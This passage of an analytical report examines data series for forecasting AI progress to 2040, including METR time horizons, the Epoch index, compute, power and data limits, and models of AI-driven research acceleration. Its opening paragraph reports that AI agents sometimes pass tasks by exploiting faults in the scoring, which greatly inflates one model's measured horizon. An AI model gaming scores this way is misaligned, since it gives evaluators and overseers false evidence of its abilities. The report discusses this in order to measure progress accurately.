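Cheating had a much larger effect. An AI agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to find such runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, METR's result ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it treated these runs. That is a factor of at least 24, or about a year and a half of progress at the same doubling time. Neither value shows whether the model could have completed the tasks without cheating. A modeller should record both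 and avoid fitting a trend through either one alone.

The human times are uncertain too. In a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR averages only successful attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A bias in the other direction comes from the people METR hires, who know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. METR thinks its times are therefore probably longer than an expert would need.

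These errors affect the estimated growth rate much less. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and real growth is faster than the chart shows. The doubling time is less stable when the tasks change, since the January update alone shortened the post-2023 figure by about a fifth.

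Equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks two to 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through much of this range in 2024, so a trend that starts in that year may be steeper partly for that reason. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

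In November 2026, METR extended the series with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The 16-hour warning applies to the January suite, and a modeller who moves to the new suite would need to check models that took both before joining the two series.

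METR does not test every important model. By August 2026, for example, it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A year without a new record could therefore mean slower progress or just fewer tests.

### Saturation and the need for a linked index

Single benchmarks usually become too easy to separate leading models sooner than METR's suite has. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a 2020 test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. When it came out, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, only a few points apart. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles intended to resist memorisation, came out in March 2025, and by February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85%.

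Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests its training data may have included the questions.

If each benchmark stays useful for two years, a forecast to 2040 will need about seven in succession. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks by estimating the difficulty of each one and the capability of each AI model together. Averaging the scores would make progress appear to go backwards whenever a new, harder test was added.

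Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 130 on the index and a new one 155, both with a slope of 0.15 (the numbers are invented). When a model's capability rises from 150 to 160, its expected score on the old test goes from 95% to 99%, which is hard to tell from noise. On the new test it goes from 32% to 68%. A statistician can use the scores of models that took both tests to estimate how much harder the new one is and put both results on one scale. This method doesn't work if nobody gives the new test to the older models.

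Each link adds some error. If seven links each had an independent error of about 2 points, the combined error would be about 2 × √7, or 5.3 points. If all the errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 14 points, which is how much the best score has risen each year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

A December 2025 copy of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put this growth at 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. In another analysis, Epoch AI found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Epoch AI compares this acceleration of about 90% with a 40% acceleration in METR's series, which it dates to October 2024. Both series accelerated in 2024, but by different amounts, so a modeller who needs the size of the change should use both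 figures.

Individual scores are uncertain too. The 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, ran from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year of growth. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, as the website Globaia notes in its copy of the data. Anyone comparing a 2026 score with a 2030 score should take both from the same edition of the index.

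Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double about every 4.3 months. METR's estimate of the doubling time for the 50% horizon since 2023 is 131 days, which is also about 4.3 months. The match is encouraging, but it cannot confirm METR's trend because the rule comes from the models METR tested.

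### Use

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI. Companies often annualise it by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, so $2 billion in one month becomes $24 billion a year even if the next month is worse. Revenue can also mislead when prices change, because a company that halves its price and sells twice as much has the same revenue but twice the use.

Outsiders have had to rely on company statements and leaks for much of this series, but Newsroom America reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts, so a modeller can replace the annualised figures with audited ones as they appear, and record how much the two differed.

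Adoption figures depend on what counts as a user. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and research on Denmark that found minimal economic effects through early 2024. These findings are compatible because someone can count as a user after trying a chatbot once, without changing how they work. An adoption series should therefore record how often people use AI and for which tasks, using the same questions each year.

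Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them need particular care. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed in late 2026. But the trial shows that people can be wrong about even the direction of the effect.

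### A grading scheme

Three questions are enough to give a series an initial grade: whether someone other than the company concerned produced or checked the figures, whether new values appear regularly, and whether the method has stayed the same or someone recalculated the old values when it changed. In the scheme below, a series that passes all three gets an A, one that passes two gets a B, and any other gets a C. The grades are judgements about the series described above.

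| Series | Independent | Repeated | Same method | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in company accounts | Yes, auditors check it | Yes | Yes | A |
| Training compute | Yes, outside estimates | Yes | Yes | A |
| Power of working data centres | Partly | Yes | Yes | B |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Yes | Few estimates | No | C |
| Time horizon | Yes | Yes | No, the tasks changed | B |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one edition | A |
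| One benchmark, run by outsiders | Yes | Until it saturates | Yes | A, for about two years |
| Benchmark scores from developers | No | Yes | Often not | C |
| Revenue in audited accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | A |
| Revenue from leaks or statements | No | Irregularly | No | C |
| Adoption in a regular official survey | Yes | Yes | If the questions stay the same | A or B |
| Company figures on its own use of AI | No | Irregularly | Rarely | C |

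A grade measures only reliability, so capital spending gets an A even though it reveals almost nothing about what AI systems can do. The time horizon gets a B but is much easier to connect to real work. For a model to 2040, the Epoch index is the better series to extend because it can continue after any one test stops being useful. The time horizon helps explain what a score means in practice. Compute and spending show whether developers can afford the growth the model assumes, and audited revenue shows whether customers are paying for it.

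Independence is often the hardest of the three to judge. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's result. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Models also often score lower when outside evaluators test them than when their developers do.

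Some evidence falls between the categories. METR, which is independent of Anthropic, estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Company data can be valuable where no outsider has access. From such data, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Figures like these still belong in the model, but their C grade is a reason to give them a wide error range.

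### Testing RAND's ratings

Sarma and colleagues have published their own ratings for six signals about when AGI might arrive.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation they give |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Shift of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants are not representative |
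| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | The relationship may break with new methods or tests |
| Specific timeline predictions | Low | No track record, and high sensitivity to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No consensus between disciplines |

According to a note under the original table, the ratings assess how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. "High" for compute means the data point steadily in one direction, but a modeller may still be unable to work out from the number of chips when AGI will arrive.

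Compute deserves its rating for consistency, but the case for its independence is weaker, because the note relies on two studies, from 2022 and 2024, that both have Sevilla as first author. Independent estimates from a second research group would make the rating more secure. Capital investment deserves a high rating as a measurement because auditors check the accounts, but it is less independent as evidence about the future. According to the review, optimistic forecasts attract funding, so heavy spending may partly reflect the forecasts it seems to support. Spending also pays for the compute, so a modeller should not count a rise in both as two separate pieces of evidence.

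The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates is the hardest to defend. Surveys, prediction markets and computer models did move the same way, so the evidence is consistent. But the review acknowledges that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. Many of them also react to the same new AI models. A medium rating would fit the review's criteria better.

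A "medium" rating is reasonable for scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. They have held consistently within the current approach to AI, but nobody can yet test them on training runs much larger than today's. The low rating for specific dates is also reasonable, because the 2023 survey of AI researchers found that the format of the question alone can move the median answer by more than a decade.

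The table leaves out time horizons, the Epoch index and benchmarks because Sarma and colleagues deal with capability measures separately. A modeller who relied on the table alone would have well-rated data on money and chips but no ratings for measures of AI capability.

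## Extending trends to 2040 and finding where they bend

A modeller with a graded series must still choose a curve to extend it. This choice only modestly affects a forecast for 2027, but it can affect a forecast for 2040 more than everything else in the model.

### Three growth curves

Let x be the measured quantity, x₀ its starting value and t the time since the start. Exponential growth follows the equation

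dx/dt = r × x, which gives x(t) = x₀ × e^(rt)

On an exponential curve, the growth rate r stays the same however large x becomes, so the doubling time is always ln 2 / r. A modeller who uses this curve assumes that nothing runs out and that progress does not make further progress easier.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the growth rate rises with x:

dx/dt = k × x^(1+ε), which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/ε)

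Here k and ε are positive constants, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The curve reaches infinity at the finite time T. If the first doubling takes four months and every later one is 10% shorter, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must fail before T. The equation suits a modeller who expects AI to speed up AI research, at least for a while.

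Logistic growth has a ceiling K:

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀) × e^(−rt))

The modeller assumes that the ceiling is fixed and that the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which is steepest at its inflection point, half the ceiling.

### From 16 hours to 2040

A 50% time horizon of 16 hours was roughly the most that METR's task suite could measure in April 2026. Over the 176 months from then to December 2040, a horizon starting at that level would double 44 times if the doubling time were four months, and about 25 times if it were seven. Both doubling times are plausible readings of the record.

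| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 512 hours | 116 hours | 4.4 |
| December 2030 | 262,000 hours | 4,100 hours | 64 |
| December 2035 | 8.6 billion hours | 1.6 million hours | 5,500 |
| December 2040 | 281 trillion hours | 593 million hours | 475,000 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the lower figure for 2040 is a task that would take 10,000 people about 30 years, and the higher figure is one that would take all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers 40 years. Nobody has a task that large to set, so nobody could test whether an AI had reached either figure.

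The two lines are more useful in the near term. The faster line reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around June 2027, and the slower one around April 2028. They reach a working year (2,000 hours) around August 2028 and May 2030. A planner can work with a gap of less than two years, but by 2040 the lines differ by a factor of 475,000, which makes them almost useless for forecasting that year. The modeller needs to know whether and when growth will bend before then.

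### Why the bend is hard to see in advance

If progress follows a logistic curve, a modeller watching the data would miss the start of the bend. The growth rate on such a curve is r(1 − x/K), where x is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate has fallen by only 10%, which lengthens a four-month doubling time to about 4.4 months. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 changed by about 20% when it enlarged its task suite. METR (2026) adds that its results become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approach the limit of the suite.

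The warning before the bend is also short. A logistic curve rises from 10% to 50% of its ceiling in ln 9 / r, where r is its early exponential growth rate. That is about 3.2 times its early doubling time. If the early doubling time is four months, the rise takes about 13 months, and the curve reaches 90% about 13 months after that.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025. They acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either a sigmoid or an exponential, and that their fit is not directly comparable with METR's. They minimised the error in the horizon itself, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominated the result. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models far more influence.

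The single sigmoid soon proved wrong. It placed the inflection point in mid-2025, when leading models had time horizons of roughly two hours. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fitted ceiling must have been near four hours. Even the low end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above that. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this case with others where forecasters predicted a bend too early. Year after year, official projections showed growth in solar power levelling off and falling birth rates stabilising, but both trends continued.

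The second model in the paper by Ge and colleagues treats capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. They estimate that the first passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. They also prove that a product of sigmoids spaced out in time grows roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. If this model is right, the trend continues only while researchers keep finding new methods. Alexander describes the same pattern in the airspeed record. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each improved and then reached a limit, and the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody would pay for a successor.

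When a trend's causes are unknown, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. AI Futures Project uses the same rule. He calculates that a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years. By the same formula, its chance of lasting another 14.7 years, to the end of 2040, is 7 / (7 + 14.7), or 32%. That is a reasonable starting figure for someone who knows nothing else, but a good deal is known about what AI developers need to buy.

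### Money

Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing at about 70% a year and their operating cash flow at about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis that The Decoder reports. Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The results published that autumn fit the projection. GlobalData's figures in IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) show more cash going out than coming in at Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle, though not at Microsoft. Capital spending can now keep growing at the same rate only if lenders and shareholders help fund it.

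The sums are already large relative to the whole economy. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells at 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. In a scenario from a Brookings paper, covered in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), AI infrastructure spending averages 3.63% of US output through 2032 and totals $10.3 trillion. That annual share would be larger than in two earlier American infrastructure booms.

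Capital spending this large cannot keep growing by 70% a year for long. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $777 billion in 2026. Four more years of 70% growth would bring that to $6.5 trillion in 2030, about 18% of the American economy at the size the Brookings figures imply. The analysts' consensus in the same data is much lower, at roughly $1.1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. UBS expects growth of 40% in 2027 and 7% in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.

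Money therefore looks like the first limit to slow growth, around 2028. That could easily happen later, because UBS had just raised its forecasts, and analysts who predict a plateau may be repeating the solar mistake. Even if spending stayed flat, the amount of new capacity bought each year would grow by about 30% annually if chip performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate, though it has recently been growing 2.5-fold a year.

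### Chips

That 2.5-fold rate, which Epoch AI measures from chip sales since 2024, is already down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, which is the product of a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from making more of them.

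Training runs have grown faster than the stock of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that one leading run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, while installed capacity was growing 2.3-fold. If both rates continued, a single run would need every AI chip in the world sometime between 2030 and 2032, so the two rates must converge before then. Companies can also take capacity from one another. However, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together already used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share could grow at most three- to fivefold.

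Building more factories is slow. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip plant takes two years and a new plant takes four to five, so a new plant approved at the end of 2026 will deliver chips in about 2031. It also estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 on the old trend, but the longer waits move that date to about 2035. The size of this effect is uncertain. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal.

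### Power and grid connections

The largest training runs of 2025 drew over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI expects the largest to draw about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power stations produce. It also gives a growth rate of 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, 100 megawatts would grow to only 4 gigawatts by 2030, and reaching 10 gigawatts would require starting from nearly 250 megawatts. Either amount is hard to supply at one site, but developers can spread a run over several data centres, or bypass the grid with their own gas turbines or with solar panels and batteries.

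Company plans have not yet run into this limit. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's capacity growth would slow only from threefold to 2.5-fold a year. The long waits for transformers could still delay particular sites, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

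Local delays are therefore likely from now on, but a general limit before 2030 is unlikely. One projection in *AI in 2030* puts AI's share of the world's electricity use at about 1.2% in 2030, with its consumption growing about 1.6-fold a year until then. Ten more years of growth at that rate would bring AI's consumption to about 130% of the world's total electricity use in 2030. Unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far, growth in AI's power use has to slow well before 2040.

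### Data

The stock of public text written by people is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens (words or pieces of words), and training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates in one passage that a leading training run could use all of this text before 2027, and in another that this could happen before 2030. Including images, video and audio might multiply the stock by ten, which would delay that point by 28 months if training sets kept growing at the same rate.

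Text that AI systems generate themselves is potentially a much larger source. For DeepSeek's R1 model, tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers led to trillions of tokens of training material. This works well in mathematics and programming. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that such training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. If so, running out of text would slow progress much more. In the post's scenario, training compute also grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and progress that took about six years after ChatGPT could then take another 20 to 25. The supply of ordinary text will probably start to limit training before 2030, but whether that slows capability depends on whether training on AI-generated text can give models new abilities, which researchers have not settled.

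### Time for experiments

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because one that takes too long loses to one that starts later with better chips and methods. Leading runs seem to have settled at around two months. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from 4.5-fold a year to about 2.7-fold, possibly from 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, if they could afford them and enough were available.

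Experiments outside computers are slower still. Epoch AI notes that any drug that passes clinical trials and gets approved by 2030 is already in development. This limit already applies, and it slows the use of AI in medicine more than the progress of AI itself.

### What slower compute would do to the time horizon

These limits act mostly through compute, so the modeller needs a link from compute to capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive one from two assumptions. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, meaning training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute (E), and ideas may become harder to find as A rises:

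Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the long run, the second equation makes A grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. A slowdown in compute therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would double the horizon's doubling time.

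Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. On a log-log plot, the horizon rose in a nearly straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They do not consider the evidence decisive. They then projected horizons using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the simple trend, the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date at 80% success moved back seven years. More distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth.

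Recent growth has been faster than the seven-month trend they started from, so their dates are probably too late, but the proportional rule is still useful. If compute growth halves at the end of 2028, the rule lengthens the doubling time on the faster line in the example above from four months to eight. The horizon doubles eight times before the slowdown and 18 times after it, for a total of 26 doublings by December 2040 instead of 44. That is almost the same as on the line that doubles every seven months throughout. The date of a slowdown can therefore affect the forecast for 2040 as much as the disagreement over the current growth rate.

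The main weakness is the assumption that compute, not researchers' labour, limits new algorithms. That assumption excludes a future in which AI systems doing research keep progress going with the chips already installed. The rule fits the slowdown and trend branches better than the feedback branch.

### Adoption

The logistic curve suits adoption better, because the share of firms that use AI cannot exceed 100%. The Centre for Future Generations cites Eurostat figures of 8% of EU businesses in 2023 and 13.5% in early 2024. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of x/(K − x), where x is the share and K is its ceiling, rises by the same amount every year, so two points are enough to fit the growth rate r once the modeller has chosen K.

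With a ceiling of 100%, the curve passes 50% in 2027 and 90% around 2031. A curve with a ceiling of 50% fits the same two points exactly. For 2025 the curves give 22% and 21%, a difference too small for a survey to detect reliably, but for 2030 they give 84% and 48%. Early adoption data provide little evidence of where adoption will stop, so the modeller has to argue for a ceiling on other grounds, such as how many firms do work that AI can help with.

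Adoption figures also depend on who counts as a user. A survey by Strand Partners found that 33% of EU businesses had adopted AI in 2023, four times Eurostat's figure. A firm counts once whether it uses AI for one task or a thousand, so use can keep growing long after the share of firms using AI levels off.

### Will diffusion be slow?

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which Nguyen and Fithian cite as the stark contrast to *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption by people and organisations, and argue that different things limit the speed of each stage. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor until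 they rearranged the building and the work around many small motors, which took decades. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, users also need evidence of safety, which they can collect only through careful use in practice. On this view, a model that passes every benchmark in 2028 could still have modest economic effects in 2035.

The counterargument is that a capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, could do much of the work of its own adoption. It could connect itself to a company's old software, write the training material and test its own output. If it works through the same email and documents as a remote employee, the company may not have to reorganise much. Competition also pushes firms to adopt AI, because a firm that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

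Evidence so far supports parts of both positions. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users within about two years of launch, while official surveys still found only a small minority of European firms using AI. Paying demand is growing fast where the infrastructure already exists. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. None of this shows AI systems removing the obstacles to their own use, which is the reply's prediction. The reply is most convincing for work that happens entirely on computers and is easy to check, and least convincing where a regulator has to approve the result, someone has to accept legal liability, or a company has to replace machinery.

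In the model, this dispute is about whether r in the adoption curve stays constant or rises with capability. If capable agents doubled r from 2027 onwards in the European example with a ceiling of 100%, adoption would reach 90% around 2029 instead of 2031. The gain would be larger for a slower process, since doubling r throughout a 30-year transition would shorten it by 15 years. But a higher r does not raise the ceiling, K. If the law requires a licensed person to do a job, firms cannot hand it to AI until the law changes, however capable the systems become.

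## Modelling how AI speeds up AI research

A forecast based on hardware alone leaves out the research that AI systems do. Better AI can write the code for experiments, choose which ones to run and find cheaper ways to train models, and the resulting models can do even more research. The stronger this loop is, the more the feedback branch differs from the trend branch.

### The research law and its threshold

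Economists often describe research with a law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A. For example, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The law is:

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

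The projections of time horizons under slower compute growth use the same law with experimental compute as the only input. Here research effort, R, also includes people and AI systems, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g:

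g = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

If research effort R stays constant, the growth rate g of efficiency A falls as A rises. If R grows at a steady rate, g settles at λ/β times that rate. Economists call λ/β the return to research. For example, if effort and efficiency both triple every year, the return is 1.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research and the hardware is fixed. Research effort then depends on efficiency:

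R = c × A^φ, which gives g = k × c^λ × A^(λφ−β)

Here φ is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. The growth rate rises with A only if the exponent λφ − β is positive. The condition for acceleration without more hardware is therefore:

(λ/β) × φ > 1

The left side is the strength of the loop. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

In both invented cases below, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research that AI systems can do on the same chips (φ = 1), λ is 0.6, and the first doubling takes six months. The cases differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

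| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the loop | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Sixth doubling | 3 months | 12 months |
| First 32-fold gain | 23 months | 40 months |
| Next 32-fold gain | 12 months | 81 months |

Full automation of research is therefore not enough for acceleration. With β = 0.8, machines design better machines, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. This case contradicts the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

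A loop below the threshold can still greatly speed up efficiency growth if hardware keeps growing. Let F be the strength of the loop, and suppose the other contributions to research effort grow at a constant rate. Efficiency eventually grows 1/(1 − F) times as fast as it would without the loop, or four times as fast when F = 0.75. The feedback branch therefore requires only a loop strong enough to lift growth clearly above its recent rate, even if the loop isn't self-sustaining.

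### Experiments as a bottleneck

A million AI researchers would still have to share the available chips. They could write code much faster than people do, but they would have to wait for their experiments to run. A production function with two inputs shows how much this matters:

X = (w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is research output, C is compute for experiments, L is research labour and w is the weight of compute. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, they are interchangeable, and the further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcer input limits output.

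With w = 0.5, ρ = −1 and both inputs starting at 1, the model describes a team that spends half its time coding and half waiting for results. If AI multiplies labour by 100 and compute stays the same, output rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. Another hundredfold increase in labour would add only 1%, while doubling compute instead would almost double output again.

The result depends heavily on ρ. AI Futures Project's median estimate is −0.155, which with equal weights means that 100 times the labour produces 6.7 times the output. The group also assumes diminishing returns to coders working in parallel, so 100 times as many coders do only ten times as much work, which reduces the gain in output to 2.9 times. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to use changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how well labour replaces compute.

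Bottlenecks also weaken the loop as it runs. In the example with ρ = −1, a 1% increase in labour at first adds 0.5% to output, but after the hundredfold increase it adds only 0.01%. A loop that starts above the threshold can therefore fall below it.

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI can also change which experiments researchers run. A company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute, or choose more informative experiments. Nobody knows how much this can help, but the possibility is the main reason the AI Futures Model treats research judgement separately from coding.

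### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project builds its simulation around the research law. Research effort is the output of experiments multiplied by "research taste", which means skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Research effort raises software efficiency, which increases effective compute. This makes AI better at coding and research taste, which raises research effort further.

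In the first stage, AI automates coding. The share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. Doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another, so the last tasks that need humans hold back the rest. The stage ends with the Automated Coder. By then, extra coding labour adds less and less to progress, because compute for experiments is limited.

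In the second stage, AI automates research taste. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI replaces the people whose taste is worse than its own, so the company's average taste improves slowly at first and faster once AI surpasses most of the staff. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

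In the third stage, AI improves beyond the best humans. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional. Growth slows again as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

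The simulation can produce what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. This happens when taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, which is the same threshold condition as before, with λ = 1 and taste as the only part of research effort that improves. With Eli Lifland's December 2025 settings, 38% of simulations met this condition. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

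The main parameters are:

| Parameter | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on coding labour | The gain from more coders in parallel | 0.5 |
| Exponent on experiment compute | The gain from more compute | 0.65 |
| ρ | How easily coding labour replaces compute | −0.155 |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | How severe the compute bottleneck is | 90% interval from 2 to 201 times |
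| Taste at the 99.9th percentile | The value of judgement in the human range | 3.7 times the median |
| Growth of AI taste with effective compute | How fast AI goes from coding to superintelligence | Estimated from how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |

The 90% interval for research with unlimited coding labour spans a factor of about 100, so modellers can agree on every equation and still disagree widely about the outcome. The treatment of taste is also speculative. If taste keeps rising at the same rate beyond the human range, an AI about nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have roughly 50 times (3.7³) that researcher's taste. A survey with 12 responses provides a little support within the human range, but there are no data beyond it.

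Lifland's simulation gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. In August 2026 the group simulated the leading model's training runs, which lowered the estimated chance of very fast transitions, because a better training method helps only after someone has trained a model with it.

Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures Model to eight parameters in February 2026, and his version gave a similar result, predicting 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

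### Tying effective compute to the Automated Coder

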